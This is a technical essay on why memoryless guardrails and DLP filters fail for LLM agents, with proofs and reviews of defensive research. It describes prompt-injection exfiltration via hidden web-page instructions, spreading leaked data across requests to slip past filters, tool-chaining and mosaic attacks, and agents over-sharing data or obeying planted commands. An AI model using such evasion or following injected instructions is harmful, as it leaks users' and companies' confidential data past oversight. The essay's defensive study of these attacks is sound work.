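| Bedrock guardrail with Converse | User and assistant text from the conversation, or only the parts the developer marks | Bedrock doesn't store the content | Yes, if the program resends them and leaves them open to checking |
| Bedrock InvokeGuardrailChecks | The chosen checks and one or more messages | The request has no session identifier; the program has to keep any history | Yes, if the program includes them |
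| Model Armor prompt check | Prompt data and optional language settings | Google mentions logs but no conversation record for use in later verdicts | No, if the developer follows Google's advice |
| Azure Prompt Shields | One prompt and up to five documents | Microsoft stores some data to run the service and monitor misuse | Only if the developer adds them to the submitted text |

The default Converse guardrail doesn't evaluate tool results, tool definitions or the arguments in a tool call, which is a serious gap for an agent. In the billing task, it would check the customer's question and the final reply but not the billing record or the staff note. If the agent used a tool to email the record to someone, the guardrail wouldn't check the email either, because its text would be in the tool arguments.

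Marking parts of the conversation narrows the check further. In AWS's example, the developer marks only a request for heavy metal songs, and the guardrail reports that it assessed 39 of 72 characters. This figure can help an administrator notice skipped text. AWS's documentation states both that the guardrail skips all unmarked text and that a word filter still checks it, so a developer who relies on either behaviour should test it.

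InvokeGuardrailChecks can fill the gap around tools, since a program can call it before or after any step. AWS's *Concepts* explains that a call may contain one message or a sequence from several turns, each with the role of system, user or assistant. Tools have no separate role, and AWS's examples submit tool output as a user or assistant message. The complete request format in AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* has no session identifier, so developers who want to include earlier messages have to send them in the call.

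AWS's own sample agent submits a single text to each check, so every decision is stateless. It checks tool output for email addresses and Social Security numbers, but it checks the final reply only for harmful content and doesn't check tool arguments at all. In the billing task, these checks would detect an email address in the customer's record and then allow the agent to repeat it to anyone.

A check that receives the full history might still not relate one message to another. The personal-data check in InvokeGuardrailChecks reports the position of each item in each message, which a detector could do by reading the messages separately. Catching the leaked staff note requires comparing the record with the reply, and reporting positions doesn't do that.

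### Why short inputs are the default

Rereading the transcript on every turn takes more computation as the conversation gets longer. In a 20-turn conversation with 500 words per turn, a classifier that reads only the latest turn processes 10,000 words in total. One that rereads everything so far processes 500 words on the first turn, 1,000 on the second, and so on up to 10,000 on the last, for a total of 105,000, or 10.5 times as much. This ratio grows with the length of the conversation.

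Bedrock measures usage by the amount of text evaluated, and AWS's *Using the API* shows that it counts each check separately. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has a setting that limits the Bedrock guardrail to the latest user message. According to its documentation, this can improve performance and reduce costs in conversations with several turns. Caching lets a classifier reuse its earlier computation on text that hasn't changed, which can reduce the computation needed for a longer input. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this to keep their exchange classifier's computation manageable while the model writes.

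Each check also adds a delay. In AWS's heavy metal example, the guardrail takes 240 milliseconds to process 39 characters. At that speed, checking each turn twice would add almost ten seconds to a 20-turn session. Cloudflare expects at least half of its requests to Llama3-70B to finish within a second. A delay of that length is tolerable for one prompt but slow for an agent that makes dozens of tool calls.

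Chatbots normally stream a reply, displaying it as the model writes it, but a guard that needs the complete reply makes the user wait until the end. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that most open guard models work this way. Qwen3Guard therefore has a streaming version that assesses each token as it arrives, using all the tokens before it. *NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming guard that doesn't need training data with a label on every token. Its tests of existing streaming guards counted a reply as unsafe if the guard triggered at any point, so a longer reply gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm.

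Anthropic's probe averages its logits over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word is less likely to stop a harmless reply. The averaging may also reduce the effect of a brief disclosure on the score. That might matter more for DLP than for weapons advice, since a password can be a single word.

In Bedrock, developers can either hold each part of a streamed reply until the guardrail has assessed it or release text while the assessment continues. Model Armor can judge each chunk separately or collect the chunks and judge them together. Releasing text early is risky because the customer may read a secret before the verdict arrives. An email that an agent sends through a tool is easier to hold, since nobody is watching the agent write it. The program can wait for the complete message and take a few extra seconds to check it against the transcript.

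## What a decision without memory cannot enforce

To enforce some rules, even a very good detector has to check each message against the transcript, although this takes time and computing. Two trajectories are enough to prove that no detector can enforce these rules without the check.

### Two trajectories with the same ending

Suppose a town council uses an agent to answer emails from suppliers. A building firm asks for the budget for a new playground. The agent opens the published tender notice and replies, "The budget is £80,000." In a separate session, the same firm asks for the budget for a roof repair. The council keeps this budget secret so that bidders don't all bid just below it. The agent opens a confidential estimate, which happens to give the same amount, and again replies, "The budget is £80,000."

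The council's policy permits the playground email and forbids the roof email. If both have the same subject line, sender and recipient, a stateless filter has to give them the same verdict. It either allows both and leaks the estimate, or blocks both and withholds a published figure.

Let D(m) be the filter's verdict on message m, and let P(h, m) be the verdict the policy requires for m after history h. The filter enforces the policy only if D(m) = P(h, m) for every history h that can precede m. Here the policy requires "allow" after one history and "block" after the other, and D(m) can't equal both.

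Randomizing the verdict doesn't help. A filter that blocks this email with probability p wrongly blocks the playground reply with probability p and misses the roof leak with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always sum to 100%. A larger model faces the same limit, because the proof doesn't depend on how the filter reaches its verdict. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves more generally that the available information fixes the best possible trade-off between false blocks and misses, and that no combination of detectors using the same information can beat it.

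When leaks are rare, the filter with the fewest errors may catch none of them. If only one in 100 emails with this wording reveals a secret, a filter that allows them all is right 99% of the time.

In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove a similar limit for tool calls and show how it can affect a real system. Their verifier is a language model that checks each change an airline's customer-service agent wants to make to a booking. The airline's policy may require the customer to have confirmed the change, which the tool call alone can't show. When the researchers removed the conversation with the customer from the verifier's input, it lacked the evidence it needed and blocked every change in 104 test runs that required one. The agent still correctly handled 99% of the runs that called for a refusal, compared with 96% when the conversation was restored.

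A list of permitted actions, or allowlist, makes the opposite error. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two actions that are each on the list but need a review between them. A memoryless allowlist let the agent reach a forbidden state in 33 of 48 test cases in which the agent's plan had drifted. The test used rules about sequences of actions, so the figure illustrates the proof but doesn't estimate how often deployed agents break such rules.

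Ordinary permissions have the same weakness. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a database and send email. An administrator can withdraw either permission, but if the agent needs both, permissions alone can't stop it from emailing what it has just read.

A model given the history won't necessarily use it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in their data. Both cases in a pair contained the same action and the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that reads only the action can do no better than chance, or 50%. When the source was included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher score in about 97% of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56% of pairs,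 and a half-billion-parameter model in 50%.

### One remembered bit

Such a rule can need very little memory. Schneider's example in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. He represents the rule as a security automaton, a set of states with transitions that specify which steps the program may take next. The automaton has two states, q_nfr ("no file read"), where it starts, and q_fr ("file read").

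| Current state | Step the program is about to take | Result |
|---|---|---|
| q_nfr | Anything except a file read, including a send | Allow it and stay in q_nfr |
| q_nfr | A file read | Allow it and move to q_fr |
| q_fr | Anything except a send | Allow it and stay in q_fr |
| q_fr | A send | No transition exists, so reject it |

A single bit can store the state, with 0 for q_nfr and 1 for q_fr. For the council, the automaton would change state only when the agent reads a confidential file. The bit is still 0 when the agent sends the playground email, so the system allows it. In the roof session the bit is 1, and the system rejects an email with identical text.

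The system enforces the rule by running the automaton alongside the program and checking each step against the automaton before the program takes it. Schneider's basic mechanism terminates a program that attempts a forbidden step, but he notes that substituting an acceptable step makes no material difference. An agent system could therefore block the email and let the agent continue. *Tether* (2026), a system for enforcing stateful policies on agents, uses almost the same example, a ban on network access after the agent reads a sensitive file.

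Some rules need more than one bit of memory to enforce. In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) ranks monitors by what they store about past events. Memoryless monitors, which have only one state, rank lowest. Monitors that store the set of past events, but not their order, rank higher and can enforce the "Chinese Wall" policy, under which a consultant who has seen one bank's files may not open a competing bank's.

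A monitor that records only the set of past events can't enforce a policy that depends on their order. Suppose the council requires a person to review the agent's work after it opens a confidential file and before it sends an email. An agent that opened the file and then had a review has the same set of past events as one that had the review first, but only the former may send the email. Fong's proofs use the same method of finding two histories that a monitor can't tell apart, then showing that the policy treats them differently.

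Other rules need counters. Ray shows that a system can cap the money an agent transfers to each recipient per day by keeping a separate running total for each recipient each day. More flexible counters make a policy harder to check before deployment. If a rule can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero, no program can determine in every case whether the rule could ever fire. Daily caps avoid this problem because their totals only rise and the rule compares each total with a fixed limit.

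However large the memory is, it has to record something that distinguishes the permitted case from the forbidden one. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) considers a monitor that examines each pass through an agent's loop separately. If its observations have the same probability distribution in attacks and in harmless sessions, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Storing those observations doesn't help, because the stored record has the same distribution in both cases too. The council could keep every email its agent sent and still be unable to tell the two replies apart if the log omits which file the agent opened. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats reliable provenance, a record of where data came from, as a prerequisite for rules that depend on history.

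### Ten records, sent one at a time

Counting rules fail in a different way, because the messages needn't be identical. Suppose a filter blocks any message that contains ten or more customer records, much as some of Purview's ready-made policies start blocking at ten card numbers. An agent sends 100 messages to one outside address, each containing one record for a different customer. The rule never fires, and all 100 records leave.

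A running count adds up the records across messages. The total reaches ten at the tenth message, so the system blocks that message and limits the leak to nine records. The stateless rule doesn't limit the total. An agent that put nine records in each of the 100 messages would send 900 without triggering the rule.

An administrator could lower the stateless threshold to one record, but the filter would then block an agent from sending a customer their own bill. A running count can also raise false alarms. If a support agent sends each of 100 customers their own record, a count for the whole session triggers at the tenth customer. A separate count for each recipient, like Ray's payment totals, stays at one. But it would also stay at one if somebody collected the 100 records through 100 different addresses, so the designer of a disclosure budget has to decide what to count as well as where to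 set the limit.

### Four harmless facts

Aggregation is harder to count because the messages may not contain any sensitive records. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees receives an anonymous complaint, and a manager asks the human resources agent about its author. Over four turns, the agent reveals the author's department, office, start year and role.

| Fact | Share of employees it fits | Employees who fit this fact alone | Employees who fit every fact so far |
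|---|---|---|---|
| Department | 1 in 20 | 500 | 500 |
| Office | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Start year | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Role | 1 in 5 | 2,000 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the facts are independent, so each one reduces the group by its own share:

10,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1

A stateless filter could block any reply that fits fewer than 20 people, but it would never block one here, because each fact on its own fits at least 500. A filter that remembered the earlier answers would block the start year, because it narrows the group from 50 people to five.

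The result of one person is an average. The author is certain to fit, so the four facts single out the author only if nobody else fits. Under the same assumption, the chance that none of the other 9,999 employees shares all four facts is about 37% (0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹). A fifth independent fact that fits one employee in ten would raise that chance to about 90%.

Real facts overlap. If everyone in the department works in the same office, naming the office doesn't narrow the group, and ten people still fit after all four answers. A system that multiplies the shares would overestimate the risk. It could instead count the matching employees in a staff database, if it has access to one.

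*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a deliberate form of aggregation called a mosaic prompt, in which a user obtains permitted pieces in separate contexts and combines them into something the filter would have blocked. Memory that lasts for one session would miss this, because the manager could ask one question in each of four sessions, or four managers could ask one each and compare the answers.

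### Why a stricter threshold doesn't help

An administrator might respond to slow leaks by making each check more sensitive, so that even one record or a vague description raises an alarm. But the extra false positives add up over a long session. With a 1% false positive rate and 200 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So 87% of harmless sessions of this length would trigger an alarm. To reduce that to 5%, the false-alarm rate per check would have to fall to about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

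Independence matters here too, because false alarms often cluster. For instance, the same order number may appear in many messages and look like a card number each time. If the errors coincided completely, only 1% of harmless sessions would raise an alarm, but those sessions would raise one at every check.

Misses build up in the same way. If the checks are independent, Ray gives the chance that at least one violation gets through as 1 − (1 − β)^H, where β is the share of violations a detector misses and H is the number an agent attempts. With a miss rate of 5% and 20 attempts, the chance is 64%.

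Ray also measured how much reducing misses can increase false alarms. In a test on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them malicious, Ray calibrated the detectors to keep the miss rate within a chosen target. With a target of 10%, a detector based on the open model Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. Calibration has to be cautious with so few malicious examples, so a larger set might reduce the false alarms.

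A better way to limit false alarms is to set the threshold for whole sessions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. With the method in *E-valuator* (2025), a developer controls this risk by collecting trajectories that went well, recording the highest score in each, and setting the threshold so that only a small share of those scores exceed it. For a 5% target, roughly 95% of them have to stay below the threshold.

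This works even when errors cluster, because each peak score comes from a complete trajectory. But it only controls how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. If the monitor scores the council's email by its text alone, the playground and roof replies still get the same score.

### Why a longer window only moves the boundary

The two-trajectory proof also applies to a classifier that reads a window of the last k messages. If the agent takes k harmless steps between opening the file and sending the email, and those steps are the same in the playground and roof sessions, the classifier receives identical input and must give both emails the same verdict. A window of 50 messages catches some leaks that a window of 10 would miss, but it still misses a leak if the agent opened the file more than 50 messages earlier.

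A running count is also weaker if it covers only a window of recent messages. Suppose a rule blocks any message that would bring the total for the last 50 messages to ten records. The rule stops the agent if it sends one record in every message. But if the agent's work leads it to send one record in every sixth message, no run of 50 messages contains more than nine records, and all 100 records leave over about 600 messages.

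Schneider's bit takes far less storage than a window of 50 messages, yet it lasts for the whole session. The system must update the bit when the agent reads the file, before discarding the text. A window is sufficient if it is longer than any possible session, but it still excludes events from earlier sessions.

### Limits that remain with memory

The rule "no send after reading a confidential file" is stricter than the council wants. After opening the roof estimate, the agent couldn't even email a supplier about a meeting time. The council would prefer to block only emails that reveal the estimate, but Schneider shows that no monitor can enforce exactly that by watching a program run.

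Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, in which every violation occurs at a definite step and can be identified from a single trajectory. History-based access rules are in this class, as Basin et al. (2012) note in summarizing Schneider's work. But whether an email reveals the estimate depends on what the agent would have written if the estimate had been different. If it would have written "£80,000" anyway, the email reveals nothing about the file. The monitor observes only the trajectory that happened, so it has to enforce a stricter rule, which blocks some emails unnecessarily.

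In another example from Ray, a check before each action can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The check can't reverse a payment that has gone out, and it can't block one in advance without also stopping agents that would have confirmed it.

The monitor also has to recognise every operation that reads a file or sends a message. Schneider warns that some of these operations may be deep inside the system. *Tether* gives the example of a network call inside a Python script. If the policy counts only the email tool as a send, data can leave through the script even when the bit is 1.

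A running count misses any encoded content that its detector misses, so the total may stay at zero if an agent compresses a customer list before sending it.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can completely solve this problem by judging what a message means. They assume that the model can transform its output in any reversible way the user specifies. They also assume that a filter that has to block a text also has to block every transformed version the recipient can reverse, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse.

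Suppose the filter permits "Lunch is at noon" and forbids "The budget is £80,000." A reversible transformation can swap these two sentences and leave all others unchanged. If the recipient knows the transformation, "Lunch is at noon" conveys the budget, and the filter has to block it. The same argument applies to every permitted sentence, so a filter that satisfies the assumptions has to block everything or permit everything.

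These assumptions are hard to meet. To agree on that swap, the recipient would already have to have thought of the budget sentence, so the message could only confirm a guess. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real user usually doesn't know in advance which outputs the filter permits and would need a general method, such as encryption. A filter can refuse text it can't read, but it would then also block harmless encrypted files. Glukhov and colleagues add that models make mistakes and may fail to carry out a transformation, though failure is less likely if the model can run code.

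The theorem is also about perfect filters and gives no error rate, so it is compatible with the low vulnerability rates that Anthropic measured for its exchange classifiers.

Memory weakens one of the assumptions. The user normally has to tell the model which transformation to apply, so a monitor that reads the transcript may find the instruction and reverse the transformation. Glukhov and colleagues expect this to be difficult when the instruction is a program. They rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permissible. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

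*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, language models can be built for which no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs is also infeasible in some settings. The result about prompts depends on these specially constructed models, so it doesn't establish that filters fail on the models companies use today.

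Glukhov and colleagues discuss one possible solution, restricting a model to a list of approved outputs. The council could let its agent answer only "yes" or "no", and a filter could check that rule perfectly. But "yes" would still leak something if the supplier had asked whether the roof budget was above £75,000, and seven such answers could identify one figure among 128. The filter would need a record of the questions to determine what the answers revealed.

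Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls and monitoring of users. Schneider's automaton takes that approach. It blocks the roof email because of the file the agent opened, so encoding the budget won't get the email through as long as the system recorded the read and recognises the send.

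## What is missed across turns and tool calls

The two-trajectory proof establishes that a stateless filter must miss some leaks, but not how often agents cause them. Several research teams have measured leaks that develop over a series of turns or tool calls. Their results are easy to misread, because a filter can miss such a leak for three different reasons. Suppose an agent leaks a company's customer list:

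| Reason for the miss | Example | What would catch the leak |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The agent sends one record per email, and the filter blocks only emails with ten or more | A running count |
| Wrong inspection point | The filter checks emails, but the agent puts the list in a web request | A check on web requests |
| Unrecognised content | The agent emails the list as an image, and the filter reads only text | Text recognition for images |

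A missed leak is evidence against stateless filters only if the filter missed it because it had no memory. A stateless filter could catch the web request if the company moved the filter, and the image if the company improved the filter. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would have to run the same detector at the same point twice, once with the history and once without. Most of the studies measured something else, such as how often agents leak when no filter is present.

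### Agents that send more than the user asked for

Data can leak through a chain of tools without any attacker. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this data over-exposure in *AgentRaft*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file-reading tool returns the whole transaction record, and the agent includes the card number and security code in the email.

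They define the over-exposed data, D_OE, as:

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_int ∪ D_nec)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the agent retrieved, and D_trans is everything it sent. D_int is what the user asked it to send, and D_nec is what the task requires even if the user didn't mention it, such as a recipient's ID. The formula takes what the agent sent, removes the requested and necessary items, and keeps whatever is left that came from the original source.

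AgentRaft is a program that searches for such flows before a developer releases an agent. It first works out which tools can supply data to others by comparing the type of data each function returns with the types other functions accept. A language model then discards connections that make no sense. Every remaining path from a function that retrieves data to one that passes data to a third party is a possible leak.

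For each path, AgentRaft generates roughly five user requests that ask for only some of the fields in the source. It runs them, tags the fields that the user didn't request, and follows the tags through the agent's log. If a tagged field reaches the last tool, three language models vote on whether the task needed it, using principles from European, Californian and Chinese privacy law.

Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from an online directory but tested four agents of their own, which had 121 functions in total. The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and handled office work, software development, social media and data analysis.

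| What they counted | Total | With over-exposure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths between tools | 608 | 347 | 57% |
| User requests | 3,035 | 1,158 | 38% |
| Data fields sent, in over-exposing requests only | 2,756 | 1,803 | 65% |

The 38% is the best guide to how often a single task goes wrong, since each path had about five chances to fail. The 65% covers only fields from requests that had already led to over-exposure, although Lin and colleagues describe it as a share of all transmitted fields, so the share across all requests must be lower. AgentRaft designs every request so that the source contains more than the user wants, so the 38% applies to tasks in which the agent has something extra to send. An agent's ordinary work may include fewer such tasks.

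The accuracy of the vote is harder to assess. In a sample from the office agent, the three models judging alone wrongly flagged 32, 38 and 42 of the same 94 necessary fields, or 112 wrong flags in total. Lin and colleagues report that voting reduced the number of wrongly flagged fields to four. But if only four fields had received more than one wrong flag, there could have been at most 102 wrong flags, three on each of those four and one on each of the other 90. A majority vote on those verdicts would have left at least nine wrongly flagged fields, so either the models judged differently in the combined test or one of the figures is wrong. Nine errors would still be few compared with the 165 fields that the vote flagged correctly.

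Lin and colleagues measured leaks but didn't run a DLP filter, so their results don't show which leaks a filter would miss. Their two case studies of commercial products suggest that a stateless filter would catch only some of them. In Shortwave, an email assistant, a user asked the agent to share a workspace ID, and the agent also sent access tokens. A credential detector could flag the tokens by checking that email alone.

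A user of Pokee, another agent product, asked it to send a Zoom account ID to a course provider, and it also sent the user's phone number and email address. The same message would have been fine if the user had asked the agent to include those details. A filter can't distinguish these cases without the user's request, which is in the conversation history.

### Disclosure over a long conversation

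In other cases, the person talking to the agent is trying to get the data. Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, tested whether agents could keep a secret under persistent questioning. In one scenario, a hospital's agent answers an insurer's questions about a claim and may discuss the patient's latest visit but not the family's medical history. In the other, an agent arranges a job interview and may reveal only the free slots in a calendar.

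Das and colleagues gave a language model up to 100 turns to learn one forbidden fact by asking questions. The model either followed a multi-step plan or chose each question based on the last reply. They compared this questioner with two earlier designs, one that started afresh with every question and one that held a continuous conversation. Each figure below comes from 20 conversations or sets of attempts, and all the models were 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

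| Secret | Fresh start each time | Earlier multi-turn design | Planned questions | Reactive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 15% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Confidential meetings | 0% | 0% | 35% | 45% |
| Other job interviews | 0% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

Each conversation accounts for five percentage points, so the difference between 55% and 75% could easily be chance. The difference between 15% and 75% is much harder to explain by chance, especially as the questioner without memory got 100 attempts. More capable questioners also did better when they asked planned questions about family history, with success rising from 55% for a model with 8 billion parameters to 90% for one with 70 billion.

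These results show that memory helps the questioner, but not what it would add to a filter, because the agent's defence, a set of written privacy instructions, was the same throughout. The agent also had its own memory, which kept the last five exchanges word for word and a summary of everything earlier, but it still disclosed the secrets.

Some of the disclosures were obvious from a single reply. In one example from the hospital scenario, the agent mentions a fatal heart attack on the mother's side of the patient's family. A filter given the rule about family history could flag that sentence without any other context.

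Other secrets leaked by inference. In one conversation, the agent mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly concluded that the patient had depression. To measure this, Das and colleagues had a model guess the patient's mental health condition from a list, then repeat the guess 20 times with a different part of the conversation removed each time. They counted a leak if the original guess was correct and at least 90% of the repeated guesses matched it. This happened in 70% of conversations with planned questions and 60% of those with reactive ones. A single clue like sertraline can be enough, so these figures don't show how often a secret could be inferred only by combining several messages.

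A separate auditor model had the true answer and read the whole conversation after every turn. It raised no false alarms about explicit disclosures. In the family-history test, human readers found 14 leaks with one type of questioner and 16 with the other, and the auditor missed one leak with each.

The auditor's detection delay, the average number of turns between a leak it caught and the alarm, ranged from 0.09 for other job interviews to three for confidential meetings, both with planned questions. With a three-turn delay, the agent answers three more questions before anyone can intervene. Even an immediate alarm comes too late to prevent the leak, because the auditor reads each reply after the agent has sent it.

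Monitoring would also be harder at a real hospital. The auditor knew which fact the questioner wanted, but a deployed monitor would have to protect every forbidden field in the record at once.

A hospital could use memory much more simply, by counting turns and sending unusually long conversations to a person for review. With an honest questioner, the agents normally finished their tasks in two to five turns, while most successful extractions took 10 to 20. Das and colleagues didn't test this approach, and it would also delay insurers with complicated but honest questions.

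### Web pages that make an agent send data

An attacker can give an agent instructions without talking to it. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any web page a user mentions, and the page may contain instructions that the user never sees. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Egress* on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a small open model. In each of 480 runs, the user asked the agent to summarize a page that contained instructions to send confidential data from the agent's context to an outside server.

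At least one request reached the server in 423 runs, or 88% (the abstract gives 89%). No requests reached it in the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply looked harmless and the data left only through web requests.

A filter that reads only final replies would miss all of those leaks. Letting it read earlier replies too wouldn't help, because the data isn't in them either. The filter inspects the wrong point in the process, as the default Bedrock guardrail does when it skips the arguments of tool calls.

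In half the runs, the page told the agent to spread the data over several requests. Lan and colleagues measured the effect with Leak@k:

Leak@k = runs with sensitive data in any of the first k requests ÷ all runs

Leak@1 is the share of runs that leak data, counting only the first request. It fell from 96.7% when the agent sent the data all at once to 26.3% when it spread the data over several requests, a relative drop of 73%. Because Leak@1 counts runs, it doesn't measure how much of the secret leaked or whether a filter would have detected the leak.

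Part of the drop comes from attacks that failed. The small model often couldn't complete the more complicated instructions, and the share of runs in which any request reached the server fell from 99% to 77%. Among the runs in which a request did reach the server, the share with sensitive data in the first request fell from about 97% to 34%, a relative drop of 65%.

These figures also contain an error. For the spread-out runs, Lan and colleagues report a Leak@3 of 15.8%, lower than Leak@1, which is impossible under their definition because any run with sensitive data in the first request also has it in the first three. They define a completion rate, the share of runs in which every part of the secret arrived, but report no result for it.

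They then compared defences, with 30 runs each. The agent sent all the data in one request, to an address clearly outside the company.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 57% | 57% |
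| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Redirect check | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on the request | 23% | 0% |
| Check for random-looking values, such as keys | 0% | 0% |

Instructions and tags rely on the model to ignore commands in the page, and it followed those commands in more than half of the runs even with both defenses in place. The list of approved domains worked every time because a separate program enforced it. That program needs only the request's destination, so its decision is stateless. The strongest result in *Silent Egress* therefore supports a stateless check that runs outside the model.

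Such a list is less useful when the agent has to browse freely, and Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker may control part of an approved site. The list also wouldn't prevent the over-exposure that Lin and colleagues found, because the user chose the recipient in those cases.

The redirect check is weaker than its score suggests, because it blocks addresses with certain suspicious features and the test address appears to have had one. An attacker using an ordinary-looking address might have got through.

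The results for the two content filters are even harder to interpret. Neither filter acts until the agent makes a request, yet the agent tried to send data far less often when they were on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model changed the form of the data or avoided random-looking values, but they don't describe any way the model could have known a filter was present. The check for random-looking values had nothing to block, so its 0% result isn't evidence that it works.

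In *Silent Egress*, Lan and colleagues also say that spreading data out gets past simple DLP mechanisms. As with the ten-record limit, the argument is sound in principle, but they tested these filters only on data sent all at once, so they didn't measure how often spreading it out works.

### Tool calls that look harmless one at a time

An agent may refuse a harmful task but carry out each step when the steps are requested separately. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this as one of five kinds of attack that unfold over time, using 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. The harmful tasks include data leaks and other damage, such as financial loss, so the success rates don't measure leaks alone.

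In an attack called tool chaining, one language model divides a forbidden task into tool calls that look harmless, and another persuades the agent to make them over up to 20 turns. The attack succeeded in 73% of cases against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and in 90% to 96% against five other agents. Trying to talk Claude into the whole task instead succeeded in 27% of cases.

The agents had the earlier turns available, but as with the smaller models in Ray's test, that didn't ensure they used them.

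Jiang and colleagues tried two defences against tool chaining, a safety reminder in the agent's instructions and Llama Guard, which they used to detect malicious prompts. They also tested a defence against task injection, in which an attacker plants instructions over several steps in the data that tools return. This defence was a small classifier trained to detect those instructions.

| Agent | Tool chaining, no defence | With reminder | With Llama Guard | Task injection, no defence | With detector on tool results |
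|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 90.4% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 86.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 82.4% | 64.7% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single-step attacks don't reliably stop multi-step ones. With Llama Guard in place, tool-chaining attacks still succeeded in about half to two-thirds of cases.

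But Llama Guard roughly halved the success rate against three of the agents, which is surprising if every step was harmless. In one published example, a single message contains the complete harmful text under a misleading description, so a classifier could identify it without the history. Llama Guard did much worse against attempts to talk the agent into the whole task, lowering the success rate by less than five percentage points. The benchmark doesn't compare Llama Guard with and without the conversation history, so it can't show how many of the remaining attacks succeeded because the guard lacked memory.

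The detector on tool results was far more effective, which again suggests that it matters where a check takes place. This detector inspects the planted text before the agent acts on it. But the comparison of defences gives no false positive rates, so the detector may also have blocked many harmless results.

*AgentLAB* also casts doubt on how far the 88% in *Silent Egress* applies to larger models. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. In *AgentLAB*, a single planted instruction succeeded in 82% of cases against Qwen-3, 2% against GPT-5.1, and none against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Spreading the attack over several steps raised the rate for GPT-5.1 to 21.5%, while Claude's stayed at zero. The multi-step attack also rewrote its text after failed attempts, so the extra steps may not explain the whole increase.

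### Comparing detectors with and without a running total

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) comes closest to testing memory itself. It compares two ways of monitoring agents that have passwords or other credentials in their context: detectors that judge each turn separately, and a method that keeps a running estimate of how much information about a credential has leaked. The running-estimate method detected attacks that the per-turn detectors missed.

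This is direct but limited evidence of a weakness in stateless filtering. Chauhan and Revankar built the test conversations themselves and call their results preliminary because the set is small and synthetic. They also warn that their estimate isn't an upper bound on the information leaked, so a credential may escape while the running total is still below the limit.

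## What is missed between agents

A company may divide its work among several agents, each with its own tools and data. A handoff is the passing of a task and its information from one agent to another. Handoffs are harder to police than a long conversation with a single agent, which has one transcript that a filter could read, even if most don't. Separate agents each have their own context, and the next agent usually receives only a message or a summary. One agent's transcript may then contain a sensitive fact while the rule about who may know it stays in another's.

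### A resignation in an outside email

Suppose an account manager, Priya, has resigned. Her human resources (HR) record includes the note "Last day 30 April. HR only until she has told her clients." One of her clients emails to request a meeting in May. The company's scheduling agent handles the email and asks the HR agent whether Priya will be available.

| Step | What passes | What is missing at that point |
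|---|---|---|
| The HR agent reads the record | The leaving date and the rule | Any sign that the date will go further |
| The HR agent answers the scheduling agent | "Priya isn't available in May. Her last day is 30 April." | The rule |
| The scheduling agent emails the client | "Priya is leaving on 30 April, so Tom will meet you instead." | The record and the rule |

A filter at the first step should allow the read, because the HR agent is entitled to the record. The second message never leaves the company, so a filter on outbound traffic doesn't inspect it. The email contains no account number or medical term, and it would be acceptable a week later, once Priya had told her clients. A stateless filter therefore can't enforce the rule, for the same reason it couldn't tell the council's two budget emails apart.

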